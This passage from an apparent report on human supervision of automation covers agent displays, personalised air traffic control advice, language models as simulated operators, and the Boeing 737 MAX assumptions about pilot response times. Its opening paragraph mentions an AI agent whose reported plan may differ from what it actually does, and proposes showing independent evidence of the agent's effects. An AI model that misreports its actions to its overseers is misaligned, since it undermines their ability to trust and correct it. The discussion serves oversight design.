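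If the agent writes the upper levels of the map, the user sees what the agent reports it is trying to do, which may differ from what it is doing. The lamp at Three Mile Island had the same defect. An ecological display of an agent would need to show separate evidence of the agent's effects next to its stated plan, such as a record of the files it has changed or the messages it has sent.

A hierarchy of the model's inner workings is much harder to draw. In DURESS, engineers chose every pump and heater for a purpose, and physical laws connect the parts to the goals. The developers of a large neural network know what they trained it to do, and they know every number inside it and the arithmetic that combines them. But no engineer assigned functions to the parts in between, because training set the numbers. Vicente and Rasmussen stated in 1992 that designers cannot construct a system's hierarchy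 if they do not know the constraints that govern it.

Even a complete list of what each part does might not be enough to detect faults the way DURESS operators do, because their method requires a relationship that holds when the system works and breaks when it fails. A network performs its arithmetic correctly whether its answer is right or wrong, so an operator would see no broken relationship.

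Designers can often avoid this problem by drawing the hierarchy of the work the AI does. If an AI system ran the two reservoirs, operators could use the mass balance to spot a leak or a badly chosen valve setting. If an agent pays a company's bills, the money that leaves the account should equal the total of the approved invoices, and a display could show any difference. A person could supervise these parts of the job without understanding the model. But matching totals do not show whether the company needed what it bought, and an agent that writes a market analysis has to satisfy very few constraints of this kind. For such work, designers again face a problem that Bennett and Flach found largely unexplored.

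## Air traffic control advice matched to the individual controller

An ecological display can show an air traffic controller which headings would keep two aircraft apart, but there are usually several, and the controller has to choose one. Suppose two aircraft at the same height and speed are flying towards the same point at right angles. The controller can turn either one to pass behind or in front of the other, or turn both slightly. According to *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017), controllers often turn one aircraft behind the other because the pair then needs less watching. Another common choice is to turn both so that they share the detour. A computer that minimises fuel or distance may recommend a different solution.

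Several attempts to automate air traffic control had failed because controllers would not accept the computer's advice. Westin, working with Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn, suspected that designers had wrongly assumed one way of solving conflicts would suit every controller. If there is no average operator, designers can instead build a separate model of each one. The researchers use the term "strategic conformance" for how closely a machine's behaviour and apparent reasoning match those of the person it advises. They call the reasoning "apparent" because the controller sees only the solution and has to guess how the machine reached it.

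### Controllers advised by their own recordings

No machine could yet reliably solve conflicts the way a particular controller would. Researchers in the MUFASA project, part of Europe's programme to modernise air traffic management, therefore secretly presented the controllers' own solutions as the machine's advice.

Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland, three of them trainees, first solved conflicts by hand in two-minute simulations. Each of four traffic scenes appeared in four versions, rotated and with renamed waypoints, so that controllers would solve the same conflict four times without realising it. The researchers then spent two weeks turning the recorded solutions into advice.

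When the controllers came back, they received suggestions that they believed came from a computer. Each suggestion gave one aircraft a new heading, a new speed or both, and the controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject it. Half of the suggestions replayed the controller's own earlier solution to the same conflict. The other half replayed a colleague's solution, which was also safe but used a different aircraft, type of instruction or direction. Controllers knew that the advice would always resolve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way. Afterwards they said they had not recognised their own solutions.

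| | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Advice accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Agreement rating, in standard deviations from the average | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Average response time | 4.9 s | 5.9 s |
| Response time when accepting | 4.4 s | 5.0 s |
| Response time when rejecting | 6.0 s | 7.2 s |

The differences in acceptance, agreement and overall response time were all statistically significant. But traffic affected acceptance almost as much as the match did. Controllers accepted 74.6 per cent of the advice in busy scenes and 57.0 per cent in quiet ones, perhaps because they had less time to evaluate it. A high acceptance rate can therefore mean that people are checking less. All the advice was safe, so the experiment could not show whether controllers would have caught a dangerous suggestion that resembled their own work.

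Controllers rejected 64 of the 256 replays of their own solutions (25 per cent), which surprised the researchers more than any other result. The project page for the follow-up study, TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, gives the number as 61.

### Why they disagreed with themselves

One possible reason was prejudice against computers. Westin tested this by telling five experienced controllers that some advice came from a colleague and some from a machine. In a questionnaire, they preferred the human adviser, but the source made little difference to which advice they accepted. Five people are too few to rule out a modest bias.

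Another possibility was that the controllers' preferences had changed. In a study of nine trainees, a display with more information about how the two aircraft's paths were related led them to solve more conflicts by changing speed. A solution recorded on one display may therefore differ from the one the same person would choose on another, which could make it harder to introduce a new interface and personalised advice together.

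Westin also reexamined the first recordings to see how consistently the 16 controllers had solved the repeated conflicts. A controller counted as consistent if at least three of the four solutions matched. In choosing which aircraft should pass first, 15 controllers were consistent in the first scene, 7 in the second, 13 in the third and all 16 in the fourth. They were much less consistent about the details. In the second scene, only one controller repeatedly chose the same aircraft, type of instruction and direction.

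Westin concluded that controllers were consistent in their general approach but not in its details. The claim about general approach needs some caution, because three matches out of four is a lenient standard when there are only two options. A controller choosing at random would meet it 62.5 per cent of the time (2 × (4 + 1) ÷ 2⁴). Chance alone would therefore produce 10 controllers out of 16 on average, so seven is no evidence of consistency. The figures for the first and fourth scenes are far above chance, but more than 90 per cent of all solutions in those scenes sent the same aircraft first, so a single model of the whole group would have predicted them almost as well.

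A personal model is worth building only where people differ from one another and each person is consistent. The third scene came closest to meeting this condition. Seven controllers consistently steered one aircraft in front of the other and five consistently steered one behind, but these 12 are only two more than would be expected if every controller had chosen at random.

Controllers may have rejected some of the advice based on a colleague's contrasting solution because it was unusual, not because it differed from their personal style. Where most controllers favour the same solution, a contrasting one is likely to be unpopular with nearly everyone. To separate these explanations, a study would need a third kind of advice, based on what the group prefers.

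### Personal, group and optimised advice

The MAHALO project included advice matched to the individual controller. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report simulations with 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden, excluding two whose data were faulty. Each controller first solved six conflicts by hand, six times each. The researchers planned to train a neural network on each controller's solutions, using images of the display labelled with which aircraft the controller had turned and by how much. *Conformal automation for air traffic control using convolutional neural networks* had already reported that networks trained on individual controllers could predict their commands reasonably well.

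Thirty-six solutions per controller were too few to train a network for each person, so the researchers built the personal models by hand from patterns in each controller's six solutions to the same conflict. They had enough data to train a network on the group's combined solutions. A third, "optimised" model ignored the controllers' preferences and learned by trial and error to keep aircraft apart with as little detour as possible.

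Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised an automated agent that handled routine traffic and suggested headings for two of the earlier conflicts. The researchers tested three levels of transparency for these suggestions. The lowest showed only a line for the new heading. The middle level added a diagram of the headings that would lead to a conflict, and the highest added a written explanation, including how far apart the aircraft would be at their closest. Controllers could accept or alter the advice, but only those in Sweden could reject it.

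| Simulation | Angle between the aircraft | Which advice controllers agreed with more |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 68° | Optimised, over both personal and group |
| Italy | 134° | No overall difference |
| Sweden | 68° | Personal and optimised, over group |
| Sweden | 134° | Personal and group, over optimised |

Personal advice did not receive significantly higher agreement than both alternatives in any of the four cases. Other measures were also mixed. In the first Italian conflict, controllers changed the planned separation by an average of 0.54 nautical miles when the advice was optimised and 1.62 when it was personal. In the same conflict in Sweden, the averages were 2.02 for optimised advice and 0.70 for personal advice, but that difference was not significant.

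Part of the explanation is that "optimised" meant different things in the two countries. For the first conflict, the Italian version aimed to keep the aircraft 6.6 nautical miles apart and gave its advice early, while the Swedish version aimed for 10.7 and waited longer. The personal models were also unreliable, since most controllers had varied their solutions. In the first Italian conflict, controllers who saw only the heading line rated the optimised advice as more like their own solution than the advice from their personal model. That result is weak evidence against matching because the match had failed. But if any advice that controllers like counts as a good match, no experiment could show that matching doesn't work.

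In a fairer test, which used a preference measured beforehand, the researchers compared the separation each controller had kept in the first session with the separation the optimised advice aimed for. Controllers whose habits were closer to the target generally responded better to the advice. There were exceptions, and the groups had only seven or nine people each, but this is stronger evidence for matching than the results from the personal models.

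Transparency had no significant overall effect, though responses tended to be less favourable when the agent showed more information. In *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, the project team had labelled the combination of high conformance and high transparency "Perfect AI". But a controller who can see exactly what separation the system is set to achieve can also see when that separation is wrong. Westin and colleagues concluded that explanations should help controllers judge the advice, whether or not they then accept it. This seems right, since an explanation is useful if it leads someone to reject unsuitable advice.

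### Acceptance against a second opinion

The practical case for matching is that a tool has no benefit if controllers switch it off. Westin thought that matching might be most useful when a new system is introduced, before people have learned how reliable it is. Matching could also make advice easier to check, because a controller who recognises a solution does not have to work out its rationale. The one second that controllers saved in MUFASA could reflect easier checking, but it could equally mean that they looked less carefully.

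In signal detection terms, familiarity may change how much advice people accept without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Westin acknowledged that personalised systems can increase trust regardless of how well they perform, and regarded this as an ethical problem. CORDIS's *Finding automation’s place within air traffic control systems*, a European Union summary of MAHALO, reports that controllers were open to the tool but reluctant to act on its proposals without inspecting them. Designers who want careful supervision have little reason to reduce that reluctance.

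Matching advice to the controller also makes it less useful as a second opinion. Suppose a controller chooses a poor solution in 4 out of every 100 conflicts. A machine that copies the controller perfectly will recommend the same poor solution in all four. If a different machine were wrong just as often but independently of the controller, both would be wrong in only about one conflict in 600. When only the controller was wrong, the machine's disagreement would give the controller a reason to reconsider.

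Westin's distinction between copying a person's solutions and copying their reasons partly answers this objection. A machine that applied the controller's criteria every time would avoid the lapses of a tired or distracted person. However, any mistaken belief behind those criteria would still affect its advice, and its designers would have to infer the criteria from a small number of inconsistent solutions.

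Matching advice to individuals also has a drawback for teams. Controllers often work in pairs and hand traffic over to each other, so they are trained to work in similar ways. Advice that reinforced each person's habits would counteract this training.

Westin and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the system optimises its solutions but lets controllers adjust certain settings, most promisingly the separation distance. The system would still calculate independently, and designers could ask controllers for their preferences instead of guessing them. This is much less ambitious than modelling how someone thinks, but it is probably the most useful idea from the two projects.

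A more recent European project, CODA, adapts the division of work instead of the style of the advice. *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) describes the project's aim as a digital assistant that shares tasks with the controller and reallocates them as conditions change. This resembles Rouse's earlier proposal for a computer that adjusts to its operator. It also raises Bainbridge's question about how people cope with changes they did not ask for.

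### Language models in place of operators

MAHALO's first session alone took about three hours of each controller's time, and the project still collected too little data. A designer could save time by telling a language model to act as a user and running it through an interface as often as necessary. Researchers have begun to compare such simulated users with people, but mostly with people who are not supervising machines.

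Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic TLX*, had 162 people draft emails, shop on a website or question a chatbot, and then rate their workload on a standard NASA questionnaire. An AI agent predicted the ratings. It did best when it was told to imagine being a person and carried out the task first, with predictions that correlated at up to 0.83 with the average human ratings. Both the people and the agent rated two harder versions of each task as more demanding than the basic one.

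Designers often need to know which of two versions is worse. The agent's predictions correlated well overall, but in two of the three tasks it ranked the harder versions differently from people. On the shopping site, people found a badly arranged page more demanding than a more complicated purchase, while the agent predicted the opposite. The telephone researchers' models had been wrong about many calls but correct about which version was worse.

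Simulated users have done worse at predicting reliance, which matters more for supervision. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, used an earlier experiment in which 50 people saw the beginning of an AI system's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The best simulated users missed the human reliance rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points, compared with 27.2 for guessing the overall human average every time. They also misjudged how much reliance depended on the question's subject, with an average error of 8.3 points, compared with 4.6 for assuming that the subject made no difference.

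Wang and Hu tested fairly small open models from 2024, and today's best models might do better. But a more capable model is not necessarily a better substitute for a person. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) cites evidence that agents with stronger reasoning make decisions closer to the theoretical optimum than to people's choices in experiments, so an operator simulated this way is another idealised user. Some researchers instead train models on human behaviour, as *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) does for usability tests, but this again requires data from the people being simulated.

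There is one direct comparison with a real air traffic controller's words. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the pilot's side of a recorded flight around San Francisco Bay and had them supply the controller's replies. The models sounded like controllers but often failed to give the right instructions. One model kept replying "Roger" and left out a required handover to the next control tower. More detailed prompts did not help, and the most detailed one did badly because the model's mistakes built up over the conversation. The researchers were testing whether AI could assist controllers, not whether it could stand in for them in interface tests, and they had only one flight to compare against.

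The evidence for simulated reactor crews is weaker. *TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used language models to play the crews at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The simulations passed 43.5 and 52.6 per cent of the checks for historical plausibility. The simulated Three Mile Island crew delayed its decision by 134.8 minutes, close to the 138 minutes the paper gives for the real crew. But a hidden moderator program privately corrected any agent heading for a "historically implausible recovery", and the agents' role descriptions drew on accounts of how the real crews had behaved. Because the simulations were steered towards known outcomes, they provide little evidence that such a simulation could predict how a crew would respond to a new display.

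None of these studies compares simulated and real operators supervising the same machine through the same interface. MUFASA's recordings would be good material for such a comparison. Researchers could give a language model a controller's solutions from the first session and ask it to predict which later suggestions that controller rejected, including those that repeated the controller's own solutions.

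## The Boeing 737 MAX: the pilot response assumed in certification

Before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, certifies an airliner, the manufacturer must show that every failure it can foresee is either rare enough or mild enough to be acceptable. Its assessment of severity often depends on how it expects the pilots to respond, so an operator model becomes part of the formal case that the aircraft is safe.

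Two Boeing 737 MAX 8s crashed after a false sensor reading set off a flight-control function called MCAS and the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed they would. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed soon after take-off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 on board.

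### A function that restarted after five seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board took part in both investigations and examined how Boeing had assessed MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing found during preliminary design that the MAX's larger engines and their housings pushed the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a high angle of attack (the angle at which it meets the air). Boeing responded by changing the aerodynamics and adding MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail.

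MCAS worked only while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. When an angle-of-attack sensor read above a threshold, MCAS trimmed the aircraft nose down, and when the reading fell again it moved the stabiliser back. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with the trim switches on their control wheels. But if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS trimmed nose down again.

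Restarting is reasonable when the sensor works, because the angle is still too high, but a sensor that wrongly reads high makes MCAS activate repeatedly. The pilots could end the cycle by setting two cutout switches, which disconnect the electric trim motor, and then trimming by hand. Extending the flaps also stopped MCAS, but pilots would not have learned this from normal use of the trim switches.

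### How a prompt response became a "major" hazard

In a functional hazard assessment, engineers ask what would happen if a function failed or acted when it should not. They classify each hazard as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. More severe hazards must be rarer, and no single failure may lead to a catastrophic one.

Boeing told the NTSB that it had based its assessment of MCAS on FAA guidance and had made four assumptions, which it used for the flight controls of all its models:

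- Pilots readily recognise a movement they did not command, and can counteract it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a specific procedure.
- Counteracting it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- The pilot acts immediately to reduce the extra force on the controls, by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
- Trained crews follow the procedures they have memorised for the failure.

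Boeing concluded that a crew would notice the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier control column, and could return to level flight with the column or the trim. If the nose-down trim continued, Boeing expected the crew to recognise a "runaway stabiliser" and follow the memorised procedure, which includes using the cutout switches. It therefore classed unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as "major". A major hazard may reduce control or redundancy, or increase the crew's workload, but the crew should be able to handle it.

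Because of this classification, Boeing had to show the FAA that the systems behind MCAS met the requirements for a major hazard. If Boeing had classed the hazard as catastrophic, it could not have let a single failed sensor cause it. The reasoning was circular, because Boeing could rate the hazard as major only by assuming that pilots would respond promptly, and that rating permitted a design that needed them to. Hollnagel and Dekker's "worker-as-imagined" was in effect a safety component, but nobody had tested it as thoroughly as the others.

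One of Boeing's conclusions also fitted MCAS poorly because it concerned continuous nose-down trim. MCAS trimmed for about ten seconds and stopped, or stopped as soon as the pilot pressed a switch. A pilot who re-trimmed, as the third assumption required, would seem to have solved the problem, but MCAS would trim the nose down again five seconds later.

### Simulator tests without the failed sensor

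Boeing tested the hazard with pilots in an engineering simulator. The testers moved the stabiliser at the same rate and for as long as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and watched the nose drop, the cues Boeing expected them to recognise. In March 2016 Boeing decided to revise MCAS for low speeds. Pilots assessed the hazard again in a motion simulator, and its classification did not change.

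Boeing told the NTSB that it had wanted to examine how pilots responded to the stabilizer movement regardless of its cause, so the testers did not simulate a false angle-of-attack reading. On a real flight, besides triggering MCAS, such a reading sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of an imminent stall, and produces warnings that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagree. Neither the simulator tests nor the part of the safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed included these warnings.

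In the simulator tests, the stabiliser was the only thing wrong, so pilots had one obvious problem and one procedure for it. On the accident flights, the crews first had to decide which of several problems to deal with. In Rasmussen's terms, the tests measured whether pilots could apply a rule once they had the sign for it, but the accident crews received signs for several rules at once.

FAA guidance allows manufacturers to assume that pilots will respond correctly to a failure. The NTSB noted that this depends partly on the manufacturer showing that the controls and warnings minimise crew errors. Boeing could hardly have shown this for a combination of warnings it had not examined.

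### What three crews met and did

The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, when a different crew landed it safely. Flight recorder data are therefore available for three crews, and the table compares them using the NTSB's account.

| | Previous Lion Air flight | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left sensor read higher than right by | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
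| Warnings | Stick shaker, airspeed and altitude disagreement | The same | The same, plus a general caution alert |
| First automatic nose-down input | 10 s | 10 s | 9 s |
| Crew's response | Countered several inputs, then used the cutout switches | Countered more than 20 inputs with the trim switches, the last few incompletely | Countered one input partly and the next fully, then used the cutout switches |
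| Outcome | Landed | Crashed | Crashed |

The captain's stick shaker started at or shortly after liftoff on each aircraft, well before MCAS could act. On Lion Air 610, the first officer asked air traffic control to confirm the aircraft's altitude and later its speed, so the crew was evidently trying to find out which instruments to trust. After the first two nose-down inputs, the crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS acted more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew kept pressing the trim switches, as Boeing had assumed pilots would, but this never removed the cause of the nose-down inputs.

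The Ethiopian crew came closer to the expected procedure. They discussed the cutout switches after the second MCAS input and, according to the recorded data, set them. But they had not first returned the stabiliser to neutral, so they had to keep pulling on the column to hold the nose up. The recorder shows two brief nose-up inputs from the electric trim about 32 seconds before the crash, so the switches were probably no longer set to cutout. Five seconds later MCAS moved the stabiliser again, and the aircraft pitched down.

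### Four seconds on paper, more than ten in the simulator

Boeing assumed that the "immediate" response to MCAS in the third assumption would take a pilot about four seconds, according to CBS News's account of the House Transportation Committee's 2020 final report on the MAX. In a 2012 simulator test, however, a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an uncommanded activation, and had found the condition to be "catastrophic".

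Some Boeing employees knew the result. Fortune (2020) describes an email of 1 November 2012 in which one employee told another that "the reaction time was long", and according to CBS News six internal reports over several years mentioned the result. Boeing did not tell the FAA or the airlines. Business Jet Traveler quotes the committee as conceding that no rule required Boeing to do so. The committee considered this an argument for such a rule.

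The difference matters because MCAS moved the stabiliser over several seconds. If the stabiliser moves steadily for ten seconds, it has completed 40 per cent of its movement when a pilot responds after four seconds, and all of it when a pilot responds after ten. The Ethiopian captain first used the trim switches about 12 seconds after MCAS began a nine-second input. He may have been pulling on the column before then, and the 2012 test used an earlier version of MCAS. Neither his response time nor the one in the test is therefore an exact measure of the response Boeing had to predict, but both are about three times the assumed value.

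*Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), a review by the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, traces the four-second figure to FAA guidance for test flights, drawing on an earlier international inquiry, the Joint Authorities Technical Review. When test pilots deliberately trigger a malfunction, the guidance has them wait before correcting it, allowing one second for recognising the fault and one to three seconds for reacting. The delay makes the test more realistic, since the test pilot knows what is about to happen. Manufacturers had apparently treated this prescribed delay as a prediction that an airline pilot would respond correctly within four seconds.

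The inquiry found no studies supporting the figure. FAA experiments with general aviation pilots had recorded response times of many seconds and sometimes minutes. These pilots usually have less training than airline crews, but a NASA study of active airline pilots also found times much longer than those in the guidance, even when the pilots expected the event. Manufacturers had to justify their assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

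In January 2019, between the two crashes, an FAA office started a review of MCAS. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* (2020), the draft found that Boeing had complied with every certification requirement, but it also implied that the reaction times assumed by both Boeing and the FAA were faulty. FAA managers were still reviewing the draft when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed, and the agency never completed it.

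### Crew performance or design assumptions

Some people concluded from the accidents that better crews would have saved both aircraft. The cutout switches worked, and pilots were already trained in the runaway stabiliser procedure. The Congressional Research Service's *Cockpit Automation, Flight Systems Complexity, and Aircraft Certification* (2019) noted that the crashes also led to a wider debate about pilots' training and qualifications around the world. An audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2022) found that requirements for how airline pilots use cockpit automation varied between countries.

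The Lion Air aircraft's previous flight is the best evidence that the situation was survivable and that a crew's actions could decide the outcome. Its pilots faced the same false reading and the same main warnings as the crew that crashed, and they found a way to control the aircraft. The comparison is imperfect, however, because an off-duty pilot was also in the cockpit on the earlier flight.

The same flight is also good evidence against the way Boeing had certified the aircraft. The successful crew did not respond immediately either. The captain used the cutout switches only after the crew had countered several automatic inputs and noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. He then turned the trim motor back on, the problem returned almost at once, and he switched it off again. This was a sensible experiment, but it was not the memorised procedure that the fourth assumption describes.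 The crew ran three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitude readings and a runaway stabiliser.

Turning the motor back on seems to have been harmless on that flight but fatal on Ethiopian 302. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual that listed the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and instructed pilots to leave the switches in cutout for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crash four months later showed that a written warning was not enough to ensure the pilot response the design assumed. Critics can reasonably say that the crew departed from a published instruction, but by then the pilots were holding a heavy column with the stick shaker running, and the switches controlled the electric trim they would normally have used to relieve the load.

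The successful captain's report shows how hard the problem was to diagnose. After landing, he told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude warnings and a light for the pressure in the system that gives the controls their feel. The NTSB's list of his complaints does not include the stabiliser moving by itself, although he had used the cutout switches to stop it. The aircraft flew again with the false reading.

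Training and design may both have contributed, and the NTSB did not determine how much each did. Its chairman at the time, Robert Sumwalt, stressed in an NTSB statement that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions. On the narrower question of certification, the evidence favours the critics of the design. Boeing had assumed that any qualified crew would readily recognise the problem and act at once, and none of the three crews did. If training standards differ between countries, a manufacturer that sells aircraft worldwide also has to design for those differences.

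### Seven recommendations

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to have Boeing revisit every MAX safety assessment that assumed pilots would respond to a failure immediately and correctly. Boeing should consider all the warnings that might accompany the failure and, where pilots might respond differently, change the design, the procedures or the training. The NTSB wanted the same for all other airliners certified in the United States, and asked the FAA to alert foreign regulators.

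Another two recommendations were that the FAA develop tools for validating assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to serious failures, and then write those tools into its regulations and guidance. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had already reported in 2002 that nobody could evaluate the probability of human error with a particular design, and that the existing qualitative methods were not very satisfactory.

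In its last two recommendations, the NTSB called for design standards for diagnostic aids and then a requirement to install them. These aids should help pilots see which action matters most when several warnings appear together. The NTSB compared the MAX crews' difficulties with those on Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. French investigators found that the successive failure messages had not enabled its crew to identify blocked airspeed probes as the cause.

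For the MAX, an effective aid would have traced the stick shaker, the airspeed warning and the altitude warning to one sensor. Boeing had certified an alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors as a standard feature, but Business Jet Traveler reports that, according to the House committee, it did not work on about 80 per cent of the fleet. Even a working alert would only have identified the sensor, and the pilots would still have had to know that a faulty reading from it could move the stabiliser.

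### Predicting crew errors

GAMA's 2023 review turned the recommendations from the various MAX inquiries into 15 of its own. The international inquiry had wanted the FAA to establish appropriate response times from scientific studies, but GAMA proposed that the industry develop a method for demonstrating realistic times, which the FAA could then refer to in its guidance. Manufacturers know their aircraft best, but they benefit from favourable assumptions. The chairman of the working group behind these publications comes from Boeing.

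GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) sets out one such method. A team that includes human factors specialists, pilots, system designers and safety engineers lists the crew's tasks step by step. For each action, the team goes through a set of possible errors, such as doing it too late, too much, in the wrong direction or on the wrong control. It then describes how each error would unfold if nothing prevented or corrected it, and classifies the result using the severity classes that engineers use for failures. Finally, it takes the safeguards into account and classifies the result again.

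If a pilot enters the wrong heading after take-off, the worst outcome without safeguards could be a collision with another aircraft, which is classed as catastrophic. If a traffic warning gives the crew time to correct the course, the worst outcome may be a large increase in workload, which is classed as major. GAMA recommends accepting an error in normal operation if its class with safeguards is major or lower. A large drop between the two classes means the team is relying heavily on a safeguard, which therefore needs closer scrutiny.

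GAMA's method is a clear improvement on assuming a correct response, because it instructs manufacturers to expect mistakes even from trained, healthy and rested pilots. But it still has its own operator model. It suggests analysing one error at a time and assumes that the written procedures are correct. Like the underlying regulation, it excludes poor manual flying skill and reckless conduct. It also counts only errors that designers can reasonably expect in service. GAMA's examples of unlikely errors include operating a distant control unrelated to the task.

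These limits would have mattered for MCAS. The Ethiopian crew's difficulties built up as they corrected the trim incompletely, switched off the trim motor with the nose still heavy and then, apparently, switched it back on. An analyst who examined each step alone could easily have judged it recoverable. On Lion Air 610, the initial error is not obvious, since the crew countered one input after another as intended. GAMA also recommends no acceptable severity for errors made while responding to a failure, because the failure already imposes one. For those errors, the manufacturer has to argue more generally that the aircraft gives the crew the information they need in time.

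GAMA and the NTSB also differ about what methods are available for assessing pilot error. In 2019 the NTSB thought that there were probably more rigorous, validated ways to assess how well a design tolerates pilots' errors. In its 2024 method, GAMA tells manufacturers to assume that no validated method can reliably predict how probable an error is. The two positions are compatible, because a designer can study whether crews recover from an error without knowing how often they will make it. But certification still has no figure for how often crews misinterpret the effects of a sensor failure, although it has one for how often the sensor fails.

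### Three to five crews

A special committee that reviewed the FAA's certification process found it effective but, according to FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*, considered some assumptions outdated. The committee recommended tests with several failures and with pilots who resemble those who will fly the aircraft. Existing guidance asked for representative pilots but did not explain in detail how to choose them.

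GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests*, published on 22 December 2025, recommends three to five crews for a certification test, including crews from the regulator. The crews should include early-career pilots with about the minimum hours needed to fly the aircraft, as well as pilots with more than 3,000 hours. Both captains and first officers should take part. Where practicable, the pilots should come from at least two or three geographical, cultural or language backgrounds.

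GAMA's example ranking for certification tests lists airline pilots first and the manufacturer's development test pilots last. The order is roughly reversed during early design, because test pilots are better at working with an unfinished aircraft. A test pilot who helped design the system or write the scenario should not take part in the assessment. Training before the test should not dwell on one alert, because the crews would then expect it. Each of these rules addresses a weakness of the four-second figure, which came from pilots who knew which fault was coming.

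A test with only three to five crews can easily miss a dangerous response. Suppose that one crew in ten would respond dangerously to some failure. A test would then show no problem 73 per cent of the time with three crews (0.9³) and 59 per cent of the time with five (0.9⁵). A manufacturer would need 29 crews for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the problem at least once. Even if all five crews respond safely, the result is statistically compatible with a rate of dangerous responses of up to about 45 per cent.

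A small test can still reveal a severe problem. If two crews in three would lose control, as happened on the three MCAS flights, the chance that three test crews all cope is 1 in 27. Those flights are not a random sample, but the calculation suggests that using too few pilots was not the main reason Boeing missed the problem. Realistic warnings and unprepared crews would have mattered more than extra pilots. The predictive analysis is meant to cover the rarer errors, which GAMA acknowledges may never appear in a test.

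The method is also voluntary. GAMA allows manufacturers to weigh the use of representative pilots against cost, availability and confidentiality, and to use their own staff when airline pilots are not available. It also notes that repeated emergencies in a simulator may tire pilots, shake their confidence or teach them responses that would be wrong in the aircraft they normally fly.

A test that uses the right pilots may still not be independent. A Senate Commerce Committee report alleged that Boeing improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times when the agency was recertifying the MAX after the crashes.

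### The FAA's guidance on reaction times

Congress made some of these changes compulsory in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The Act requires manufacturers to use pilots of varying experience from the airlines expected to fly a new aircraft. It also ordered an expert review of the assumptions behind certification, including pilots' response times when several conflicting warnings appear. Once the FAA has issued regulations based on that review, it may certify a new airliner only if the manufacturer has used realistic response times. The Act sets no figure in seconds, but the manufacturer must support its times with test data, analysis or another technical method.

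The FAA has since revised its requirements for system safety assessments (FAA, 2024), and its *Certification Reform Efforts* describes closer examination of manufacturers' assumptions about human factors, including response times. Broderick, in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update*, reported that the agency aimed to issue revised guidance on reaction times by the end of 2025. Whether it has done so is unconfirmed. GAMA's paper on choosing pilots still cited the existing guidance on recognition and reaction times nine days before that deadline.

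The FAA certified the largest version of the aircraft, the 737 MAX 10, on 20 October 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026) calls it the first commercial aircraft certified under the Act's full requirements. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it has an enhanced angle-of-attack system, which Boeing plans to introduce across the MAX family, and that the approval triggers new safety requirements for the existing fleet. Better angle-of-attack data should make a false activation less likely, but it does not establish how long an airline crew needs to recognise a failure they have not been told to expect.

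## The driver as monitor of an automated car

The MAX crews had several minutes to work out what was wrong, but a driver supervising an automated car may have two or three seconds. Many cars now on sale can steer, brake and keep their distance from the car in front, but the driver has to watch the road all the time and take over when the system makes a mistake. Engineers call this Level 2 automation, on a scale from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Its designers assume the driver can watch for hours with almost nothing to do and then act at once.

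### Why reliable automation is hard to watch

The half-hour limit on attention that Bainbridge reported comes from Norman Mackworth's experiments. People watched a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps and responded when it occasionally took a double step. Psychologists call the decline in detection over time the vigilance decrement. In signal detection terms, someone who has watched for too long may become worse at telling a signal from noise (a lower d′) or wait for stronger evidence before responding (a higher cut-off k).

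Reliable automation makes monitoring harder even for someone who is wide awake. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) cites research showing that people are worse at detecting a system's failures when failures are rare. It calls the resulting lack of attention automation complacency.

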